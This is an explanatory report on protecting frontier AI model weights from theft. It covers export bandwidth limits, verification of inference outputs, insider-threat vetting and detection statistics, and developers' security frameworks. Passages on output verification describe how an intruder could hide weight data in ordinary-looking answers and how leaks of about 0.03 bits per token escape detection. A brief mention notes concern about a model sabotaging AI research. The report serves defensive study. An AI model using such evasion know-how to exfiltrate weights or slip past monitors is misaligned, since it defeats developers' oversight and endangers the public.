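The trillion-parameter model consists of 8 trillion bits. Transferring it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

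A thief may not need to copy all of a model's weight data. Many models still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the model's actual size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole model (1 TB) | A tenth of it (100 GB) | A page of 3,000 characters |
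|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Instant |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 5% of the model per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years | 2 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for researchers at SL3) | 285 years | 29 years | 27 seconds |

RAND converts the last of these limits to about 100 bits per second, but it is nearly 900.

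The limit has to cover everyone together, even if each researcher also has a personal quota. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy out the whole model. Fifty working together, or one intruder with fifty stolen accounts, would need 20 months, or only two months for the useful tenth.

### What delay buys

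*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts exfiltration, or smuggling data out, by speed. A very fast leak is over before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives the company a chance to notice and cut the connection. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

Suppose a company reviews its outgoing traffic once a week. A thief sending data at 1 gigabit per second would finish days before the review, while one limited to 1 megabit per second would have taken 76 gigabytes by then. That is less than 8% of the model but three quarters of the useful tenth, so a company that takes RAND's discount seriously would want a lower limit or more frequent reviews.

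Limiting upload speed delays theft, but the delay helps only if someone is monitoring for it. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's documents for almost a year before anyone examined the records, and at 1 megabit per second a thief could upload more than three complete copies of the model in that time. A limit does make theft easier to spot, because a slow connection running at full capacity for weeks is conspicuous.

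In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how much data can leave the environments that hold its weights. It described them as more experimental than its other controls and did not say what the limits were. It expected to lower them until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Introducing the limits had already been useful, because the company first had to find out where its data was going. Anthropic added that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and might eventually have to move its weights to isolated networks. Separately, Anthropic and, reportedly, OpenAI restrict where data can go by blocking outgoing connections by default.

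Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded from its scope sophisticated insiders with access, even temporary, to systems that process weights. These insiders have the best opportunity to steal the weights. An export limit would still slow them down, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop them.

### Answers have to leave

A company that sells access to a model must send the model's answers outside its network. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and, in the worst case, copy out a one-terabyte model in about a day.

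RAND's SL4 example, a limit of 5% a year, would prevent this, but it allows only about 12,700 bits per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 400 tokens a second, shared among everyone using the protected site. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to it. Both groups may be right about different systems, because a tight limit is workable for a research server that returns test scores but not for a popular chatbot.

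Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers instead. A separate, trusted computer reruns the model on a customer's request, using the same random numbers as the original server, and compares the results. Untampered answers should match almost exactly, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to fit the stolen data within that variation. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic able to carry stolen data, so a one-day theft would take more than 200 days. The method should also catch faulty server settings, which is a good commercial reason to install it. However, the largest model tested was about a thirtieth the size of the trillion-parameter example. The checking computer also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company then has to protect. A cryptographic proof could confirm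 an answer without a second run, but producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model on the scale of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a statistical test that a company can apply after every answer without the risk of a false alarm growing over time. Some slow leaks, at a few hundredths of a bit per token, still escaped detection over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking the trillion-parameter model would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000, about the length of a long magazine article. Checking answers can therefore protect the bulk of the weights but does little to protect small secrets.

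### Who maintains the barrier

Most of these barriers still depend on administrators, who have to install the export limit, update the chips and sign the approved programs. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for instance with a cable that can't carry more data. An insider couldn't change the cable remotely and would have to get into a guarded room. Changes to the code around the weights should also wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see them and object.

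RAND also recommends running a program that constantly tries to contact the outside world from inside the protected area. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

### What is in use and what is proposed

| Barrier | State of development |
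|---|---|
| Restricted storage and encryption | In use; Anthropic listed both among its controls in 2025 |
| Export limits | In preliminary use at Anthropic since 2025 |
| Confidential computing | Available in commercial chips, with the gaps described above |
| Isolated networks for weights | A possible later step for Anthropic in 2025; required in the SL5 draft |
| Checking answers by rerunning the model | Research on models of up to 30 billion parameters |
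| A tamper-proof module that holds the weights themselves | Proposal; RAND knew of no working version in 2024 |

Chips with confidential computing are on sale, but a developer may not run its largest models on them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed to do. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and the tamper-proof module eighth, which suggests that both remain unfinished. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in the results, but the conflicts they describe mainly concern audits, testing and the oversight of AI agents.

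The SL5 draft comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and chips because these take years to change. Each set of weights would sit in an enclave within a single building, behind a hardware export limit, and the enclave would be part of a larger network with no outside connection. Only signed code could run there. Enclaves would have no direct network link to each other, so anything too large for the limit would have to be carried between them on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and have not yet chosen a figure for the limit.

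The design is mainly meant for a company whose best model works mostly on the company's own AI research. No customers are waiting for that model's answers, so the design avoids the problem of serving a model without solving it. For serving, RAND proposes a tamper-proof module that could run or fine-tune a model but would have no function for releasing the weights.

Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but the acknowledgements state that this doesn't imply endorsement, so the draft is not a commitment by either company. RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach that level.

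### Weights or ideas

The argument for guarding weights first is that they combine everything the developer has paid for, including the computation, data and methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it, while someone who steals a method still needs the data and computation to train a model. On this view, protecting the weights protects the company's lead because competitors must then spend as much as it did.

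The opposing view is that a company's lead depends on what it can build next. Stolen weights give the thief today's model, which loses value once the developer trains a better one, but stolen methods remain useful for training later models. If the computation needed to train a model of a given quality keeps halving every eight months, a thief who obtains sixteen months of unpublished progress can train an equally good model with a quarter of the computation, and may save a similar share on the next one.

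Known cases lend this view some support. Ding took documents about data centres, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations at OpenAI. The leaked weights of Meta's and Mistral's models came from copies the companies had given to outsiders. But insiders may take ideas because weights are harder to reach, so these cases don't show that they prefer ideas.

The answer also depends on the thief. A criminal group that wants a model without safeguards has no use for a training method, but a rival laboratory with its own chips and engineers might gain more from the method than from the model. Methods also lose their exclusive value when other researchers discover or publish them. Weights could become more valuable relative to methods if models take over much of the research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, because a thief would also obtain the system that invents the next methods.

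Protecting weights is therefore not enough to protect a company's lead. Protecting them closes the easiest route to a complete copy of the model, which is reason enough to build the barriers. But a rival can still catch up through better methods or distillation, and an export limit set to stop bulk theft prevents neither. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, someone can send out a page describing a training method in 27 seconds, and an engineer who remembers the page can take the method out without a connection.

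## Vetting and monitoring staff

Barriers around data can't stop every theft, so companies also check applicants, record what employees do, look for unusual behaviour and close the accounts of people who leave. These measures work only if someone judges a particular person correctly, whereas barriers apply to everyone alike.

| Measure | What it observes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Identity, criminal record, past jobs | Before the person starts work |
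| Continuous evaluation | Changes in finances, foreign contacts, travel or conduct | At intervals, or when someone's access changes |
| Access log | Who opened, copied or changed which file, and when | Records at once, but helps only when someone reads it |
| System that flags unusual behaviour | Departures from what a person or team normally does | During the act or soon after |
| Decoy file | Anyone who opens a document that nobody's work requires | As soon as someone opens it |
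| Physical sweep | Hidden microphones, cameras and other unknown devices | After someone has planted the device |
| Exit procedure | Open accounts, unreturned equipment, recent downloads | When someone resigns or the company dismisses them |

The usual commercial background check covers only criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. It can expose an applicant who lies about the past, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to an honest one later. It also can't predict coercion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* recounts how robbers took £26 million in 2004 from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The robbers kidnapped both managers' families. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but a court acquitted him.

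Logs record nearly everything, but they are useful only if someone reviews them. Google held evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads for most of a year before anyone looked at it. Decoy files are easier to monitor because they have inviting titles but no real use, so hardly anyone has an innocent reason to open them. However, an internal AI assistant that indexes every document will open the decoys too, so the company has to block its access to them or disregard the assistant's activity.

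Sweeps find a recording device only after it has started working. OpenAI staff discovered the recorder in their conference room about two days after prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan planted it. If a company swept each room once a week, a device would run for three and a half days on average before being found. OpenAI also tells employees to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case cleaning or kitchen staff are compromised, and to avoid wearing its logo outside the office, Mint reports. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* cites a *Financial Times* report that the company put fingerprint readers around its offices.

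Exit procedures are the least controversial item in the table. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* lists closing accounts after termination as a separate practice. Wang's deletions in Beijing show what can happen when a company forgets to close an account. A good procedure also includes a review of the person's recent downloads. Ding copied his whole collection to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

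### Why most alarms are false

The base rate is the share of a population that has a trait. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and five are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The company's detector catches 80% of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags four of the five malicious people and about 50 of the 4,995 honest ones. Only about 7% of the people it flags are malicious (4 out of 54), even though it classifies about 99% of staff correctly.

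| Change to the example | Malicious people flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| The detector catches all five | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| It covers only 250 people, who include two of the five | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| A second, independent test with the same error rates checks everyone flagged | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |

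Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct, but catching more of the malicious staff hardly changes it, because honest people make up nearly all the staff and trigger nearly all the alarms. Monitoring a smaller group helps only if that group contains a higher proportion of malicious people. If the five malicious employees are spread evenly through the company, a group of 250 contains a quarter of one on average, and the share of correct alarms stays at 7%. The company may still want to concentrate on the 250 because they can do the most damage, but it then stops looking for malicious people among the rest of the staff.

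The second test has the best result in the table, but that result assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. An engineer who has just changed teams will open unfamiliar files and enter unfamiliar rooms, so she looks unusual in both the file logs and the door records. If half of the 50 false alarms have causes like this, about 25 of them survive the second test, and the share falls from 86% to 11%. Asking her manager whether she has changed teams would be a better second test than another statistical one.

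The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detectors. Its example used a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the evidence supported. A setting that caught eight of the spies also failed 1,598 loyal employees. A setting chosen to reduce false alarms failed only 39 loyal employees but let eight of the ten spies pass. This second setting classified more than 99.5% of people correctly, but a test that passed everybody would score 99.9%.

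The National Research Council found no more accurate test to give people who fail a polygraph. Doctors, who also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, usually have one for patients who screen positive. The Council concluded that a failed polygraph should at most start a detailed investigation and never decide what happens to an employee. It accepted that polygraphs might deter some spies or prompt confessions, but these benefits depend on people believing that polygraphs work. Managers who believe this may relax other precautions.

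The example so far treats the detector as running once. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest staff every working day, investigators will get about 50 names a day and will stop taking the names seriously. Bunn and Sagan describe how this happened at Y-12, an American plant that stores weapons-grade uranium. A new alarm system there had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and set off several alarms, but nobody responded until they had spent some time hammering on the wall of the building.

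### What detectors have achieved

The best published evidence comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, explain how it scores an event, such as someone opening a document or querying a database:

1. It describes the person by role, team, meetings and the colleagues whose code they review.
2. It describes the document or other resource by who has used it before.
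3. It turns each description into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. A large distance means that this person is an unlikely user of this resource.
4. It ignores a high score if several people in similar jobs did something similar, because they probably share a work reason.
5. It combines a person's remaining scores from the past week and ranks everyone for the investigators.

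Google had too few known attacks to train such a system on, so its engineers assumed that almost all past activity was innocent and made artificial anomalies by pairing people with activity that wasn't theirs.

To test Facade, Kantchelian and colleagues asked fifteen employees to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some hunted for unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. If investigators had audited the ten people Facade ranked as most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen. The workforce exceeds 100,000, so auditing ten people a day keeps the reported false positive rate below 0.01%, but it still adds up to about 3,650 audits a year, nearly all of innocent people.

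The result probably overstates somewhat how well the system works. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that investigators would recognise every attacker they audited, and the volunteers did what Facade is designed to notice. The researchers acknowledge that Facade can't detect misuse that looks like a person's ordinary work, and Google relies on other defences for that. Facade was already in service when Ding was copying documents. The paper doesn't discuss him, but his job entitled him to read much of what he took, so he may have been the kind of insider Facade misses. Facade also doesn't yet cover AI agents, which have no meetings or colleagues to compare them by. However, Google says that in its first weeks Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected.

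An earlier American military research project also used real records. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe testing a detection system on the logs of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. An independent team inserted invented attacks into the records of about 0.2% of them, twice the base rate in the worked example. The system scored 0.979 out of 1 on one common measure, which means it would usually rank an attacker's day above an innocent one. Yet only two or three of the 50 days it ranked as most suspicious would have contained an attack. Although that was 65 times better than choosing days at random, Senator and colleagues judged the system not ready for use.

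Most other published results are based on artificial data, because companies rarely share logs of what their staff do. Researchers have long relied on a set of made-up records from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme. *ADSAGE* (2020) reports that one of the best results on this set was detecting 86% of threats with a false positive rate of 20%, which would produce 200,000 false alarms for every million records. Newer systems score better, including *RedChronos* (2025), which Li, Zhu and colleagues built around a large language model. Some of them work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company with many employees, but they too tested their system on the CERT records.

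Artificial staff are more predictable than real ones, so a detector tested on them probably raises fewer false alarms than it would in an office. The CERT records are also old. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that they contain no chat threads or proposed code changes, which are a large part of what a software company produces. *OrgForge-IT* and *Chimera* (2025) both offer replacements, which are also synthetic.

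Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write logs, then asked it and another model to find the threats in them. One message in a hundred indicated a threat, a share they considered realistic. If one employee in a hundred were malicious, the detector in the worked example would be right about 45% of the people it flagged instead of 7%, even though the detector itself would be no better. A published score therefore means little to a company unless it knows how common attackers were in the test.

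### Three engineers and one file

Even a perfect record of events does not establish intent. Suppose three engineers each copy the same confidential file to a personal account on the same evening. One wants to finish her work at home, another meant to attach his holiday photographs and picked the wrong file, and the third has agreed to sell the file. For each of them, the log shows only a name, a file, a time and a destination.

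Activity before and after the copying may distinguish these cases. The engineer working at home will probably save an edited version to the company's system the next morning. The one who copied the file by mistake may never open it, and if he notices the copy he may delete it and tell someone. The seller may have gathered other files unrelated to her current task. These signs may be absent, since the first engineer may end up doing no work that night and the seller may have needed only one file. The sale itself takes place outside the company's systems, so its logs don't record it. Intent can also change. Someone who copies a file in March to work at home may decide in September to sell it, and the record from March will be the same either way.

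The innocent explanations are also much more common. Suppose such copies happen 1,000 times a year, 900 of them to work at home, 99 by mistake and one to sell. A system that flags every copy catches the thief along with 999 other people. If the company gives staff a secure way to work at home, most of the 900 have no reason to copy anything, and if 45 still do, the thief is one of 145 people flagged. A barrier that blocks uploads to personal accounts would stop all three engineers without anyone judging their motives.

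Investigators can do great harm if they settle too early on the worst explanation. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, took highly classified information home. Bunn and Sagan write that, by his account, he wanted a backup to make consulting work easier after he left. Prosecutors accused him of stealing weapons designs for China but never proved it, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Lee had still broken the rules, and the laboratory had good reason to recover the material, which it could have done on the first day without deciding whether he was a spy.

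### Lessons from nuclear sites

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites, but took many of its cases from armies, banks and intelligence agencies. Its ten lessons all warn against comfortable assumptions.

| Mistaken assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| Insiders are a problem only elsewhere | In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her, after her security staff had prepared for an attack from outside |
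| Background checks solve the problem | In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant |
| People will act on obvious warnings | In 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, who had openly defended suicide bombers, shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood, a US Army base |
| Insiders act alone | In 1998 a group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium |
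| One good protection is enough | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal that they tested, in about five minutes each |
| Culture and discontent don't matter | A Russian institute switched off its more sensitive radiation detector every Thursday, when work next door set it off |
| Insiders don't know the defences | Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name |
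| Staff follow the rules | Managers at Y-12 told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target |
| Only malicious people do harm | Bruce Ivins, the army scientist who probably posted anthrax spores in 2001, apparently wanted to revive interest in his field; five people died |
| Prevention makes preparation unnecessary | Officials in Japan advised against an earthquake drill at a nuclear plant for fear of alarming residents, who got a drill based on heavy snow |

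The lesson about warnings probably applies best to AI companies, because it concerns ordinary office incentives. Removing Hasan would have taken a lot of paperwork, and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base, so they gave him good reviews, which soldiers called "packaged for export". His detailed local file didn't follow him from post to post. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was watching his emails. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim colleague for his opinions would look discriminatory. A fast-growing AI company has similar weaknesses, since managers change often and it is easier to transfer a difficult employee than to confront one.

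Managers can ignore warnings about a system as well as warnings about a person. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff had been telling OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that too many people had access to too much information. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. In August 2026, before the recorder came to light, it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

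Other lessons fit software companies less well. A nuclear site guards a small amount of material in a few rooms, and its staff can weigh it to check whether any is missing. Scales and door detectors don't work on copied files or remembered methods. But software companies can test their defences more easily. Bunn and Sagan regret that a truly realistic exercise at a nuclear site could put people at risk, while one that staff know about in advance proves little. Google had fifteen people play thieves among its real staff without putting anyone in danger.

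The guide describes only failures, chosen because they were instructive. It cites a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. As with the critical-path model, that figure leaves out employees who worried others but never sabotaged anything. The lessons are therefore useful for finding gaps in a company's defences, but not for estimating how likely a particular employee is to attack.

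### Clearances for AI staff

Gekker and colleagues propose that AI companies adopt parts of the security clearance system that governments use for defence work. A clearance investigation looks into a person's debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Lying on the forms can be a crime. Investigators try to judge whether the person is honest and whether anyone could bribe or blackmail them. Under the proposal, companies would check people more thoroughly the more sensitive their access was, and would repeat the check periodically and whenever that access grew.

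The security case has some force. An ordinary background check can't show that a researcher is deeply in debt or has a friend in a foreign intelligence service. Companies without cleared staff also can't receive classified warnings about who is trying to infiltrate them. Repeated checks make sense because circumstances change. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the *Wall Street Journal* (republished by Mint) that companies tend to verify a person's identity and then trust whatever the person does. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged messages with a Saudi royal over a period that fell mostly after OpenAI had hired him, too late for a hiring check.

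But clearances are far from reliable. Hanssen was a senior FBI analyst, and Aldrich Ames, who spied on the CIA for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Since 1988, American law has barred most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. Clearances also take time, and Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and make a company less attractive to top talent. Their experts ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of the top ten for importance.

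Another objection to vetting is that it intrudes on privacy. An employer that knows about a researcher's debts or depression could use that knowledge when deciding whether to promote her, and she might avoid treatment to keep it off the record. An outside body could partly address this by holding the file and telling the company only whether she may have access. This works best for a small number of posts. RAND's third security level would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. A company could examine 20 people thoroughly, with their consent, but doing the same for 5,000 would be far too expensive.

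### Foreign nationals

The dispute is most bitter over nationality. In January 2026 a group of US senators demanded an end to Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories. The Washington Times (2026) reports that as many as 3,200 had been approved in recent years and that the senators thought the vetting insufficient. Google and OpenAI were already screening staff and applicants more closely in June 2024, according to the *Financial Times*. Saxena, in *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*, cites a security analyst who argues that ties to certain countries can leave a person open to exploitation even if they wish the company no harm.

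This argument is stronger than a claim that foreigners are disloyal, because even an honest researcher's relatives are exposed to a government that can reach them. But it is a weak basis for exclusion. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 5,000 staff come from one country, and two of its five malicious people are among them. Staff from that country are nearly three times as likely to be malicious as the rest. Even so, 998 of the 1,000 are honest, and dismissing all 1,000 would leave three of the five malicious people in place.

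AI companies depend heavily on foreign nationals, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

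Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a reprint of the same article, adds that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order. A presidential memorandum from the same month instead offered companies government help with vetting. The article favours offering vetting help, along with a published framework that judges each person's access by its risk. Under such a framework, researchers would at least know how the rules applied to them before they accepted a job.

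Discrimination law limits what companies can do on their own initiative. The Civil Rights Act forbids most American employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that a statute or presidential order restricts for national security. Immigration law also generally forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export rules, however, can require companies to restrict foreign employees' access to controlled technology, because showing it to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it. These rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban based on them wouldn't have stopped Ding, who was a permanent resident.

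Screening is harder to challenge when it relies on proxies for nationality. Saxena describes a tool from the company Strider that uses AI and data about how foreign agents recruit to flag people for further checks. If the tool gives weight to a Chinese degree or a former employer in Shanghai, it may flag mostly people of Chinese origin without recording anyone's nationality. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* noted worries about growing xenophobia in an industry with many workers of Asian ancestry. A company can check the tool for bias by comparing how often it wrongly flags people from different groups.

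### When surveillance creates the grievance

Monitoring can also turn honest employees against the company. Bunn and Sagan observe that disgruntled staff are more likely to become a threat and less likely to report a colleague's odd behaviour, so a company that angers its staff weakens its best source of warnings. The National Research Council also warned that false suspicion, or just the fear of it, could drive skilled people out.

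At the invented company, the detector wrongly flags about 50 honest people for every four malicious ones it finds. If clumsy investigations turned 8% of those 50 malicious, they would create four new insiders, as many as the detector finds, and cancel its benefit. The true figure is presumably much lower, but it depends on how investigators behave. Quietly checking the logs and clearing someone in ten minutes offends nobody, but if the company suspends an engineer in front of her team, it may lose her loyalty and her friends'.

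Monitoring poses a particular risk to whistleblowers. If an engineer opens safety results from another project and sends them to a government office, her activity will closely resemble the spying that detection systems are built to flag. Even where the law forbids retaliation, the company will know who she is. If monitoring makes staff afraid to contact a regulator, outsiders lose one of the few ways they learn about dangerous models.

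European law already places some limits on workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not determined whether the employer had warned him about the extent of its monitoring. Telling staff what the company records is easy and may also deter theft. Companies can also keep the results from line managers, let a flagged employee explain before anything goes into her file, and delete the record once investigators have cleared her. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that some insiders are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, suggested starting with a list of the company's proprietary data and who can open it, which is much less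 intrusive.

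## What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see how an AI company vets its staff or whether its export limits work, so they depend mostly on what the company publishes. The main document is usually a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and the protection it plans to add if a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls risk management in the field immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

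The security of model weights illustrates his point. None of the frameworks compared below states how many people can copy the weights or how much data can leave the servers that hold them. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Attackers it claims to withstand | Attackers it excludes or leaves out | Published evidence | Recent change |
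|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Criminals, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights | States that target it specifically; insiders who can reach systems that process weights | Redacted risk reports every three to six months | In February 2026, turned its strongest protections into recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Malicious actors inside or outside the company | Names no exclusions | System cards with major models | Announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026 |
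| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those matching RAND's SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 or SL4 for automated AI research | Malicious insiders, wherever SL2 applies | Safety reports with major models | Extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers and thieves, without saying how capable | Doesn't say | Little about security | Had no framework before |
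| xAI (August 2025) | Motivated thieves without state backing | States, by implication; doesn't single out insiders | Little about security | Replaced a draft from February 2025 |

Only Anthropic says plainly which insiders it doesn't expect to stop. OpenAI's framework, as Delaney and colleagues quote it, calls for safeguards "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misbehaving models. That includes insiders, but it doesn't distinguish a resentful intern from an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, and the two require very different defences. Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with others because it uses RAND's security levels. For most of the dangerous abilities, it recommends SL2, which RAND designed to defend against outside hackers, not a company's own staff.

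Meta promises its strictest protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide when security costs too much. xAI promises protection against theft, although someone had twice changed Grok's prompt without permission earlier in the year it made that promise. Either company may have better security than its framework describes, but an auditor can only check specific promises.

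### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out

ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, sets of protective measures for increasingly dangerous models. The company activated it in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its security measures are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. They are not meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

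Anthropic's standard sorts insiders by their access. It covers "basic" insiders, who can't reach the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. The labels are misleading, because a trained spy in the marketing department counts as basic, while a clumsy researcher who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated.

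Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. From that date, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic activated the standard eight days later, so the change weakened the requirement just before the company had to meet it.

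In its changelog, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, ASL-3 mainly addresses the risk that a model helps many people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argues that many people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (wording that defeats the safeguards on almost any subject) than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affect the risk. Second, for models that automate AI research, Anthropic worried more about sabotage by the model itself than about stolen weights.

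The argument about jailbreaks doesn't account for the damage a thief could do with a single copy of a model's weights. Meta's LLaMA reached the public through one leak, and an insider who posted Claude's weights online would give everyone an unguarded model at once. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but it couldn't recall the weights. A theft is less likely because few employees are capable of it, but that doesn't limit the damage if one occurs.

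In its 2025 changelog, Anthropic said the danger didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, the company said instead that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, but the later one is more useful to an outsider because it admits a weakness.

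Although the standard excludes these insiders, Anthropic has planned some controls that address them. Its non-binding list, published in October 2024, included several clearance levels, a programme encouraging staff to report insider risks, attack exercises that simulate a malicious employee, decoys such as fake model weights, and regular sweeps for listening devices. These measures would make theft by an insider harder, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would stop one who already works with the weights.

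### What version 3 changed

Anthropic described its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, in force since February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
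|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of biological or chemical weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security research, central logs, and AI that searches the logs for suspicious conduct by insiders | Roughly SL4, plus controls that hold against any insider, including the chief executive |

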